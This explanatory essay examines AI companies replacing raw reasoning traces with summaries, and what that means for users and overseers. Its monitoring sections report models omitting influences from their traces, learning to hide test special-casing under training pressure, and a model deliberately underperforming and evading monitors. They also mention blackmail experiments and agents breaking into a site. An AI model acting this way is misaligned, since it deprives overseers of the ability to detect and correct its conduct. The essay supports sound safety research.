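Anthropic showed users Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking in February 2025, but switched to summaries with Claude 4 three months later. On 22 May 2025, the programmer Simon Willison noted that another model wrote the summaries returned by the API, and found it frustrating that customers still paid for the full text. In autumn 2025, the first few lines of Claude 4's summaries were more detailed than the rest, and Anthropic's *Extended thinking* said this helped developers refine their prompts.

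By April 2026, one model, Claude Mythos Preview, returned no thinking text unless the developer asked for a summary, according to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*. By November, this was the default for all Claude 5 and later models. Anthropic says the main benefit of leaving the text out is that the visible answer can start sooner.

### The stated reasons

One reason to hide reasoning is to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. Written reasoning is valuable training material. OpenAI deletes hidden reasoning in some situations, such as when a conversation moves to a different family of models, and describes this as a safeguard against distillation. Pachocki calls preventing distillation a secondary reason for hiding o1-preview's trace.

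The worry about imitation applies however many steps affect the answer. If only a few did, a summary that kept exactly those steps might give competitors the most useful part of the trace, so a company would have a reason to leave them out.

**Preventing misuse.** Anthropic's guide says that summaries keep the benefits of thinking "while preventing misuse", but doesn't define misuse. The term could cover distillation or dangerous information in the trace. Dangerous information can appear in a step that had no effect on the answer, so a summarizer would need to screen steps for their content, not their effect on the answer. Separately, Anthropic can encrypt parts of the reasoning for safety reasons and return no readable text for them.

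**Readability.** Anthropic describes its summaries as readable, and Google says its summaries provide insight into the model's thinking. A shorter, tidier text is easier to read whether or not the omitted steps mattered. The claim that readers lose little by reading a summary does depend on few steps mattering, and the steps that matter here are the ones readers need. Finding out whether a summary contains those steps requires experiments with readers.

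Pachocki's main reason for hiding o1-preview's trace is that showing users the raw text gives a company an incentive to train the model to make that text polite and presentable. The model could then learn to keep improper plans out of the trace while still acting on them. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) discusses this risk. If a separate model writes the summary, the company can improve the summary's wording without training the reasoning model to change its trace.

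This argument applies even if most steps are important. It is a reason to preserve the whole trace for overseers, including remarks that had no effect on the answer. It is also a reason to avoid training on the trace, but not in itself a reason to hide it, since a company could show users the trace without training on it. Hiding the trace does make it easier to avoid such training, because it removes the commercial pressure to polish the text.

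Pachocki was writing two years after the launch, and the same design also protected OpenAI from competitors. Outsiders can't easily check which motive mattered more. The design also doesn't fully protect the reasoning from training pressure. Pachocki says that models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of those interactions, which makes the reasoning harder to protect.

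### Astra and reasoning outside the text

A summary can condense only what the model wrote. In September 2026, reports suggested that OpenAI's Astra model was writing down less of its reasoning. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026) reported that a new technique improved the model's performance but would make it reveal less of its thinking.

Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*, explains how "recurrent depth" works. A standard language model passes each token through its layers once, from lowest to highest, and then produces the next token. A model with recurrent depth passes the token through one block of layers several times before producing the next one. Each pass can advance the reasoning, but the model writes nothing between passes.

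Companies have a reason to use the technique because, according to Kahn, studies have found that it can match standard models with 50% to 90% less computing power. Several experts interviewed for the article worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the method and extend it until none of the reasoning was readable.

OpenAI says it limited the technique to keep Astra's reasoning legible. *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), a commentary on the forum LessWrong, quotes Pachocki as saying that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth here means the number of operations the model must perform in sequence to produce a token. If the figure is right, Astra still has to write down intermediate results on problems that need many more sequential operations than that. But the figure doesn't show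 how much of Astra's reasoning goes unwritten, since a more capable model can do more with the same depth.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to write incriminating information in its trace. The overview doesn't mention recurrent depth. OpenAI researchers attribute the decline in monitorability mainly to a jump in the model's intelligence, not to its architecture. *Astra is hard to monitor* casts doubt on this as the whole explanation, because the decline was larger than earlier trends suggested. Settling the question would require details of Astra's design and training that OpenAI had not published at the time.

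Models can reason without writing the reasoning down even if they use a standard architecture. Pachocki says that better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, is making models much smarter even when they write no reasoning. Earlier experiments found similar behavior in standard models. For example, DeepSeek-R1 had its answer to many factual questions before it began to write.

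OpenAI's guide still gives an example of requesting a summary from GPT-6.2 Astra. Suppose such a model solved the base-16 problem by counting the bits for each digit without writing the count down. Its trace might contain only "19 bits". A summarizer could report that result, but the trace would not show how the model reached it. If the summarizer added a plausible derivation, that would be a new explanation of the answer rather than a summary of the reasoning.

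Unwritten reasoning could also make the case for short summaries look stronger than it is. If a model does more of its reasoning before or between written words, answers forced partway through the trace will probably settle earlier, and fewer written steps will change the odds of the final answer. A researcher could take this as evidence that a shorter summary is enough, even though the full trace was also missing the reasoning that decided the answer.

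## User experiments: how full and condensed reasoning affect judgement

A summary can be easier to read than the full trace but still leave readers worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this by showing people a full trace, a summary or only the answer. Other studies test the effects of reasoning length, planted errors or layout.

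### Full trace, summary or answer alone

Palod and colleagues recruited high school graduates because they wanted readers who could follow an explanation but could not easily check the answer themselves. Each participant saw eight math, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges, with answers from DeepSeek-R1. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned a 25-cent bonus for every correct judgement.

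The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups of 25, which saw:

- the answer alone
- the answer and R1's full trace
- the answer and a summary of the trace, written by GPT-4o-mini in under 250 words
- the answer and an argument that it was correct
- the answer and arguments for and against it, each under 250 words

Another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments from the question and the answer, without the trace. The last column of the table gives false trust, the share of wrong answers among those that readers accepted as correct.

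| What readers saw | Accuracy | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 53.8% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Summary | 56.2% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Full trace | 60.4% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Argument for | 58.3% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 60.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Someone who accepted every answer would be right half the time, so readers who saw only the answer did little better than guessing. Readers given a summary did slightly better, and those given the full trace did slightly better again. But each group made only about 200 judgements, so a gap between two groups would have to be about ten percentage points to stand out from chance, and the largest gap in the table is 6.6 points. Reliably detecting a difference as small as the one between the summary and the trace would take roughly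 2,200 judgements per group, or about 270 people judging eight answers each.

The paper's figures also differ slightly from one another. The summary group's acceptance rates, for example, imply an accuracy of 57.5% instead of 56.2%.

### Do explanations persuade regardless of correctness?

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments make readers accept more answers, both right and wrong. Their figures fit this conclusion for the one-sided argument, which raised acceptance of both correct and wrong answers. The full trace raised acceptance of correct answers but left acceptance of wrong ones about the same (54.0%, compared with 54.2% for the answer alone).

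Readers who saw the summary or the trace accepted more correct answers and rejected more wrong ones than readers who saw the answer alone, although the trace improved rejection of wrong answers by only 0.2 points. This contradicts the paper's claim that only the arguments for and against did both. Readers who saw those arguments accepted the fewest wrong answers, at a rate 7.3 points lower than with the answer alone. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so that difference is well within sampling error.

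The figures for false trust also contradict the claim in the paper's introduction that traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust compared with the answer alone. False trust was highest when readers saw only the answer. A footnote suggests this was because the readers knew too little to judge an answer on its own.

False trust can also fall without readers getting better at catching errors. The full trace lowered it from 47.3% to 41.9% almost entirely because readers accepted more correct answers, which made wrong answers a smaller share of those they accepted.

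Readers accepted more correct answers when shown the full trace (by 14.6 points) or the one-sided argument (by 13.6 points) than when shown the answer alone. These two differences slightly exceed their margin of error of about 13 points, but with so many comparisons, one or two could be this large by chance.

### Readers who know the subject

Before seeing the AI's answer, participants said whether they knew the solution immediately, might be able to work it out with more time, or could not solve the problem. Those who said they knew it also gave their own answer first. The table shows how accurately they then judged the AI's answer.

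| | Answer alone | Summary | Full trace | Argument for | For and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the solution | 80.0% | 79.2% | 63.6% | 76.9% | 61.5% |
| Might solve it with time | 47.4% | 51.8% | 61.7% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| Could not solve it | 46.7% | 57.0% | 58.9% | 51.2% | 56.7% |

Readers who knew the solution were most accurate with the answer alone and among the least accurate with the full trace, although Palod and colleagues say that traces and summaries seem to help most when readers know the problem. These figures come from very few judgements. In the for-and-against group, the percentages suggest that people claimed to know the solution only about 13 times, so the 61.5% accuracy probably means eight correct judgements.

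For readers who did not already know the solution, every kind of explanation was better than the answer alone. The full trace was better than the summary for both groups of less familiar readers, by 9.9 and 1.9 points, but neither gap is reliable because most cells in these two rows represent around 100 judgements or fewer. Still, the consistent advantage over the answer alone suggests that some explanation helps people who can't solve the problem themselves.

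### Helpfulness ratings

After each judgement, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They rated the one-sided argument helpful most often, in 83.0% of responses, although it was written without access to the trace. The figures were 72.4% for arguments for and against, 64.0% for summaries and 56.5% for full traces.

People who found a full trace helpful accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and were right about whether it was correct 55.8% of the time. Those who found the trace unhelpful accepted the answer 35.6% of the time and were right 66.7% of the time. People rated the trace after judging the answer, so those who had rejected the answer may have been less willing to call the reasoning helpful. The difference in accuracy therefore doesn't show that unhelpful traces improve judgement.

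Still, helpfulness ratings would be a poor way to choose what a product displays, because they favor the one-sided argument, and readers accepted wrong answers most often when they saw that format.

### What the summary and the two-sided argument contained

One of the paper's examples shows how a summary can remove what a reader needs. The problem is to evaluate a definite integral. In the trace, R1 derives a symmetry rule that simplifies the integral, integrates by parts twice and evaluates the result at both limits. The summary keeps the symmetry rule but replaces the integration with the phrase "After performing the necessary calculations". A reader who knows calculus could check the calculation in the trace but would have to redo it to check the summary.

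The two-sided argument for the same problem gives the calculation in its case for the answer. Its case against the answer mostly lists mistakes someone could make, such as forgetting to halve the integral. R1 made none of these mistakes, and its answer was correct. The reader therefore still has to work out whether an objection applies to R1's answer or only describes a possible mistake.

DeepSeek V3 never saw the model's reasoning, so if two-sided arguments do help, it can't be because they report that reasoning. They may help by giving readers specific points to check. They can also be twice as long as the summary or the one-sided argument, so part of any benefit could come from the extra text.

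### When readers know something the model doesn't

Readers who can't check a model's reasoning may still know things the model doesn't. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether seeing the reasoning affects how well people use that knowledge.

The 752 participants acted as hiring managers. Each candidate had scores for education, experience and personality fit. A formula determined who should be hired, and it gave personality fit the most weight. Participants studied ten past decisions and then judged 40 candidates. For each one, they made an initial choice, saw the AI's recommendation and made a final choice. For the first 20, they saw only the education and experience scores, as the AI did. For the last 20, they also saw the personality fit score, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have it.

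One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking, while the others saw brief or extensive reasoning from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, private information | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gain from private information | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

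When participants had private information, both brief and extensive reasoning made them agree with the AI more often (p < 0.001 for each), even though they knew that the AI was missing an important score. The accuracy gain was also smaller with reasoning, and the evidence for this is stronger for extensive reasoning (p = 0.002) than for brief reasoning (p = 0.042).

The gain may be smaller partly because participants who saw the reasoning started with higher accuracy. Chen and colleagues say that seeing the reasoning modestly improved accuracy when participants had the same information as the AI. That left less room for improvement in the second half, so a smaller gain doesn't necessarily mean lower final accuracy. The rise in agreement is better evidence that the reasoning made people less willing to rely on what they knew.

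The comparison between brief and extensive reasoning provides only limited evidence about summaries. The extensive version contained three lines of reasoning that all ended in the AI's recommendation, and the brief version contained only the first, so it cut two arguments instead of condensing all three. No participant saw a full trace, because the extensive version was itself a streamlined rewrite of Gemini's reasoning. The experiment suggests that one argument for a recommendation is about as persuasive as three. It doesn't show whether a summary that included the model's doubts would have the same effect.

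### The errors readers miss

A summary leaves out part of the reasoning, so it matters whether readers notice when something important is missing. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 400 moral scenarios, each with an image and a short text. A model wrote step-by-step reasoning that ended by judging the situation acceptable or unacceptable. The researchers left some of this reasoning intact and planted one of three kinds of error in the rest. An omission skipped an important premise or step, a contradiction made the reasoning conflict with itself, and a hallucination added a detail that was not in the scenario.

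Each of 800 people read one piece of reasoning and said whether it contained an error. They also rated how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
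| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Omissions were much harder to notice than the other errors, such as contradictions and invented details, because readers can notice a missing step only if they know it should be there. Some people who reported an omission may have been guessing, since 15.5% reported an error when there was none.

People who missed an error rated the reasoning almost as highly as people who read an intact version. When the error was an omission, 27.5% of readers missed it and gave a high rating for agreement or trust, about twice the share for the other two types of error.

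When a step is missing from a summary, readers also can't tell whether the model or the summarizer left it out. They may expect summaries to have gaps and be less suspicious when they find one, but this experiment did not test that.

Readers may have been reasonable to miss some of the omissions. Park and colleagues note that the missing premise may have seemed too obvious to state. Such cases are probably more common with moral scenarios than with math, where an answer can depend on a specific calculation.

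Tone also affected how often people reported errors, from 50.4% of the time when the reasoning used words such as "might" and "perhaps" to 40.5% when it used words such as "definitely". These averages appear to include intact reasoning, so confident wording may have reduced false alarms as well as correct detections. A summary that drops the model's hedging could likewise make readers less critical.

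Six models asked to check the reasoning missed errors, finding 30% to 68% of the omissions and 70% to 94% of the contradictions. A prompt that described the types of error raised detection of omissions from 31% to 79% without increasing false alarms. Similar instructions might help human readers, but Park and colleagues did not test this.

### Easier to read, less useful for training

The clearest benefit of summaries is that people find them easier to read. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), 100 people rated reasoning about questions such as who employed someone during a certain period. Each person saw five examples of one type of reasoning: raw DeepSeek-R1 traces, summaries of those traces, explanations based on them, or short traces generated by a program. The program's traces named the relationship between two events and then quoted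 the fact that answered the question.

The table shows some of the ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Raw trace | Summary | Explanation | Program's trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| No major gaps or missing steps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The researchers ran significance tests only between the raw traces and the program's traces, and found clear differences. The gap between raw traces and summaries is nearly as large on most measures, so it is probably real too.

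People rated the summaries as having fewer gaps than the traces, even though each summary had to condense a trace into fewer than 100 words. A short, orderly account can seem more complete than a long one full of detours. This result and the low detection rate for omissions suggest that readers often won't notice what a summary leaves out. But these participants didn't have to decide whether the answer was right when they rated the reasoning, so the study doesn't show whether the summaries misled them.

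Bhambri and colleagues also trained four small models on each type of reasoning, always paired with the correct answer. Training on raw traces gave the highest accuracy for all of them except Qwen3-8B, according to their shorter paper, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025). The program's traces, which people generally found easiest to follow, were among the least useful for training.

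Training traces did not have to be correct to be useful. Qwen3-1.7B answered 63.9% of the questions about time correctly after training on deliberately wrong traces, compared with 52.9% after training on correct ones. On a set of web search questions, correct traces led to better results, with 26.3% answered correctly compared with 20.3% for wrong traces. How much a trace helps in training is therefore a poor guide to how well it explains an answer to a person.

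For a company worried about distillation, a summary can be both easier for customers to read and less useful to competitors. A clear summary may still leave out important parts of the trace.

### Changing the layout or quoting the source

Reasoning can become easier to check without losing any steps. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gave 125 people solutions to grade-school math problems, many with a planted error. One group read the solutions as plain text, while the others saw the same steps in one of three interactive layouts, with color-coded quantities and a short list of the problem's facts.

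Readers of plain text scored 73.5% on finding errors, compared with 80.6% to 85.6% for readers of the interactive layouts. They were also slower, taking 64.7 seconds per problem instead of about 58 to 60. The solutions had only four to seven steps, so the results may not apply to traces with hundreds of steps, which *ReTrace* addresses with its visual layouts.

The format that readers prefer may not be the one that best helps them judge a solution. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people solutions from GPT-5 in six formats. The most popular format, chosen by 26%, presented a plan followed by the steps that carried it out. With this format, readers located 57.1% of planted errors and reported errors in 19.2% of correct solutions. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, they located 95.5% of planted errors and reported errors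 in 7.7% of correct solutions.

These percentages are based on few judgements, because each person judged each format only once in this part of the study. The difference in false alarms could be due to about three people, although the difference in locating errors is much larger. Each person also saw all six versions of the same problem, so they could sometimes find an error by comparing versions. Another popular format, which divided the problem into smaller questions, had the most false alarms (20.8%) but helped readers locate 90.5% of errors. Preference therefore didn't reliably show which formats worked best, but people did not consistently prefer the worst ones.

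Lim and colleagues also asked readers which step led most directly to the answer. Readers often disagreed, even though the solutions averaged only about four steps. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 depending on the format, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. A summary that keeps only the "key" steps would probably seem incomplete to some readers, even if the full solution were very short. Expertise may not settle such disagreements, since people with more education or AI experience did no better when Levy and colleagues asked how steps in longer traces influenced one another.

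Quoting excerpts from a source can also save time without replacing the source with new text. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check details that an AI had extracted from science news articles. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the wording of the AI's answer, and a third had an explanation written by a language model.

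People given the quoted paragraphs were faster than those given the full article and about as accurate. The model's explanation also saved time, but it led people to accept more answers and miss more errors. The researchers had asked the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, so this result is stronger evidence against one-sided explanations than against neutral summaries. The researchers also suggest that people may still need the full article for more complex answers.

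### What shortening changes for readers

Shortening a trace clearly makes it less tiring to read, but there is little evidence that it changes how well readers judge answers. Palod and colleagues' comparison is too small to settle the question. Chen and colleagues did not compare a summary with a full trace, but their results suggest that readers can defer too much to a short argument as well as a long one.

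The effect of shortening a trace probably depends on what the reader would do with the full version. Someone who would never read 20 pages may lose little by getting a summary, but a reader who could check a calculation can't do so if the summary omits it, and may not notice the omission. None of these experiments tested an extract of the steps that most changed the model's odds of reaching its answer, so they provide no evidence that those steps are the ones readers need.

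## Monitoring studies: what a summary can hide from an overseer

People in the user experiments judged whether an answer was right. An overseer often needs to know something else, such as whether the model cheated, and the sentence in the reasoning trace that shows this may have had no effect on the answer.

Suppose a company asks a model to repair a date-conversion program and counts the repair as successful if the program passes ten tests. Partway through its trace, the model writes, "The general fix is hard, so I'll return the expected date for each test." Programmers call this special-casing. The program then passes the ten tests but fails on most other dates. If the model would nearly always special-case the tests from this point on, even without writing that sentence, the tests pass just as often in rollouts without it, so the sentence's advantage is close to zero. Deleting the sentence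 from the finished trace doesn't change the result either, because the special-cased code is already written below it.

A line that corrects a missing bracket could have a much larger advantage if the model often overlooks the bracket. An extract of the most influential steps would then keep that line and drop the sentence about the tests, which the overseer needs.

In the blackmail experiments by Macar and colleagues, the model's statements about its own survival had little effect on its choice, but anyone responsible for the model would want to see them.

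The overseer may be the developer's staff, an outside evaluator or a customer who runs the model as an agent. Monitors, usually other language models, do much of the reading and flag suspicious behavior. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists mistakes, unauthorized actions and unapproved strategies among the things monitoring should catch. A summarizer would have to recognize all of these, including kinds of misconduct that nobody thought to describe in its instructions.

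### Influences the trace never mentions

A summary can reveal only what the model wrote, even if the summarizer keeps every revealing sentence. In 2025, Anthropic tested how often models write down something that influenced their answer. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed sometimes to the right option and sometimes to a wrong one. Some hints were neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored option A. Others suggested misconduct, such as a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the system and could decide whether to use the answer.

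Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. For the group of hints that included the unauthorized-access message, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek-R1.

These rates limit what any summary of the trace can reveal. If a summarizer preserved four out of five of Claude's mentions of the hint, a reader would learn about it in 20% of cases. In most of the other cases, the trace itself would not have mentioned the hint. A summarizer that also saw the prompt could report that there was a hint, but it would have to guess whether the hint had affected the answer.

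Traces that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so length was not a sign of openness. Anthropic expected the model to mention hints more often if it was trained on hard math and coding problems to rely more on its reasoning. The rate rose at first, but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded Claude for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. It learned to do so on more than 99% of the prompts, but in more than half of the test settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. In one example, Claude was given a medical question about what increases cancer risk, with a hint pointing to "fish". It wrote a long argument for fish and abruptly abandoned the correct option. Someone reading the raw trace might notice the unexplained switch, but a summary that turned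 the trace into an orderly case for fish would leave it out.

The questions were easy enough that the models may not have needed to write out their reasoning. Anthropic suggests that on harder tasks a model might have to mention what it is really doing. But the models in this experiment mentioned hints less often on the harder questions, so the experiment doesn't support that suggestion. The setting was also artificial, and both models date from early 2025.

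Later work found that a monitor's success depends on how an influence reaches the model. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) compares an influence given as an explicit instruction with the same influence delivered implicitly. An explicit instruction tends to appear in the trace, where the monitor can find it. Implicit influences still changed the model's behavior, but the monitor's detection rate was 41 to 46 percentage points lower in two of four settings and 11 points lower in a third. Most tests of monitoring have used explicit influences, so their results may overstate how often monitors detect implicit ones.

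### Monitoring with and without the trace

Reading the trace can still help a monitor a great deal. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had one language model check another for one kind of cheating on coding tasks. The monitor caught 60% of cases when it saw only the other model's actions and 95% when it also saw the trace.

A monitor given the actions and a summary might score between 60% and 95%, but it could also do worse than with the actions alone. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, warn that rationalizations and biased reasoning in a trace can mislead a monitor even when the model isn't trying to deceive it. A summary that repeated the model's justification but dropped its doubts would make this more likely.

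Li and colleagues leave it to future work to measure how much detection falls when a monitor reads summaries instead of raw traces. Google DeepMind's published comparisons, as Davies and Bearman describe them, cover monitors that see only actions, only the trace, or both, but none that read a summary.

A monitor's success doesn't always come from reading the trace. Li and colleagues asked models factual questions with and without a hint that cited an authority, then had a monitor identify which answers had changed. The monitor got them right on a small balanced set, but so did a simple rule based only on the final answer, so the test doesn't show that the trace helped. The researchers also ran seven analyses of the model's internal workings but could not isolate a compact mechanism behind the changes, so they don't know whether the traces described the real cause.

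In the security study, the jury of language models labeled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect across three reasoning models. In one of these analyses, a model wrote that null characters inside a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory. The jury unanimously accepted this, but two human reviewers rejected it because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character. When the researchers required the jury to quote code as evidence, it accepted almost nothing as fully correct.

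A summary would probably make this kind of error harder to catch. "Found an overflow caused by embedded null characters" states the conclusion but leaves out the details of the mechanism, which the humans needed in order to recognize the error.

### Training pressure on traces

A developer who sees cheating in a trace might penalize such traces during training. Baker and colleagues tried this and found that, under enough pressure, the model learned to keep its intentions out of the trace while much of the cheating continued.

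Google DeepMind found something similar in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the result from the company's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. When training put pressure on the traces, solution features associated with cheating rose by 26%, while words related to cheating became 61% less frequent. The share of cheating that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If cheating rose by 26%, unmentioned cheating roughly quadrupled.

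In a comparable run after Google hid the traces, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start. This makes it more likely that the pressure on the traces caused the change.

These results support Pachocki's argument for leaving the trace unpolished and showing users a separate summary. But a separate summary removes only the pressure to make the trace presentable, and companies that hide their models' traces have still trained on them by mistake.

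Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines one such mistake at OpenAI. During some of the reinforcement learning for several GPT-5 models, the language models that scored responses also had access to the traces. Anthropic had made a similar error, which exposed traces in 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

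OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, though it can't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still aims to avoid grading traces. Its main evidence was that access to the traces had no easily measured effect on the scores, and that the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. The monitorability score comes from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025), and Redwood Research had no major objections to how the score works.

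The reviewer at Redwood concluded that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the mistake had raised. The remaining concern is about effects too rare for the tests to detect. If a model mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the responses given to the faulty scorer, and the scorer penalized only those responses, the model might learn to stop mentioning them, and the monitorability score would not change.

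For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty scorer received 1.5% of the responses, so this scenario would affect 15 responses in a million. The review gives 150 in a million, apparently because of an arithmetic error. It argues that OpenAI trains at such a large scale that even this small fraction could exceed the training in almost all published research on how quickly monitorability declines. The corrected fraction is a tenth as large, and OpenAI has not published the scale of its training, which is needed to tell whether the argument still holds.

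The review estimates a roughly 3% chance that the mistake suppressed mentions of this kind. Even if it did, the trace would probably still reveal an attempt by the model to do something harmful, but overseers would lose early evidence about its goals. A summarizer that drops a rare, irrelevant-looking remark hides the same kind of evidence from readers, although the company can still check the raw trace.

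Training pressure can also affect the trace indirectly. The review notes that training a model on its visible outputs can change how it writes its reasoning, and that newer models learn partly from the outputs of older ones, so they may inherit their habits. Using a separate summary doesn't prevent either effect.

### What outsiders cannot check

The main drawback of the separate summary is that people outside the company can't see whether the raw trace is still informative. Redwood's reviewer at first struggled to evaluate OpenAI's key claims because crucial information was missing. OpenAI then answered the most important questions, but the reviewer still judged that the evidence would not convince someone who suspected the company of selective reporting.

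Davies and Bearman propose five indicators that companies should disclose. They compared the indicators with what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026.

| Indicator | Question | What the three companies disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Can qualified outsiders see raw traces and relevant details of the model's design? | Limited sharing with selected evaluators |
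| Naturalness | Can a person follow the trace? | All three report evidence, with different definitions |
| Faithfulness | Does the trace reflect the model's actual reasoning? | Anthropic and OpenAI report tests, Google does not do so systematically |
| Detection | How much harmful behavior does the monitor miss? | All three report results from different tests |
| Uplift | How much does the trace help a monitor, compared with actions alone? | All three report results from different tasks |

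An outsider with only summaries can't reproduce the scores for naturalness, faithfulness, detection or uplift, because each requires the full trace. The problem is clearest for naturalness. If a model's reasoning drifted into private shorthand, a good summarizer might still turn it into summaries as readable as before.

In a report on an incident involving misaligned agents, OpenAI printed passages from the reasoning traces next to plain-language interpretations, presumably because the originals were hard to read. Readers can compare the two and judge whether the interpretation is fair, which they can't do when shown only a summary.

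Outsiders also need raw traces to test claims about incidents. OpenAI said that its trace monitoring, if it had been running, would probably have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Outsiders could not check this claim from summaries, which might omit the passages that would have triggered an alert.

Davies and Bearman want companies to share their traces only with qualified parties, such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators working inside the companies, rather than publish them. They accept the companies' concerns about distillation and dangerous information. In a pilot assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the participating developers already shared their internal models, including raw traces, under agreed terms. Google DeepMind has said that it may grant access to raw traces when a specific safety question justifies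 it.

Disclosure may not be enough to keep models monitorable. OpenAI drew considerable criticism when it reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor, but released the model anyway.

### Monitorability in late 2026

The raw trace itself is becoming a less reliable source. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) examines two warning signs, which are how much a model can do without writing down its reasoning and how well it can control what it writes. Both are imperfect measures of monitorability, but the researchers conclude that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their traces.

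**Reasoning without writing.** In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), AISI reports that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than it expected. According to the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the report found that GPT-6 Astra could solve math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing any working, while the limit for earlier models was problems that would take about six minutes.

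Wang and colleagues found that this ability improves as the base model gets better at predicting text, and that some changes in architecture also improve it. Better prediction is a central aim of pretraining, so developers would struggle to avoid the effect without giving up other improvements. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) compiles further evidence for the link and calls on all leading companies to publish the relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done.

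**Control over the trace.** In March 2026, models' ability to control their traces looked like a minor problem. In OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, 13 models were tested on following instructions about their traces, such as writing only in lowercase. They complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, and often kept failing after noting in the trace that they had broken the instruction.

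By September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's control was substantially higher than its predecessors'. It also found that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without its monitors detecting it, and could sometimes evade them on sabotage tasks. These results come mainly from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, so they measure what it can do rather than what it tends to do. Overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text.

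The effect of reinforcement learning on control is unclear. In the March study, a small open model's control fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on math. But Wang and colleagues found that both reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models can increase control. The result may depend on the kind of training. If so, the reassuring trend in the small model is only weak evidence about frontier models.

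Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 4 Argon has no more control over its traces than Gemini 3.1 Pro, after adjusting for trace length. This is only limited reassurance because, according to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control than any other current model, and nobody noticed at its release because the test did not yet exist.

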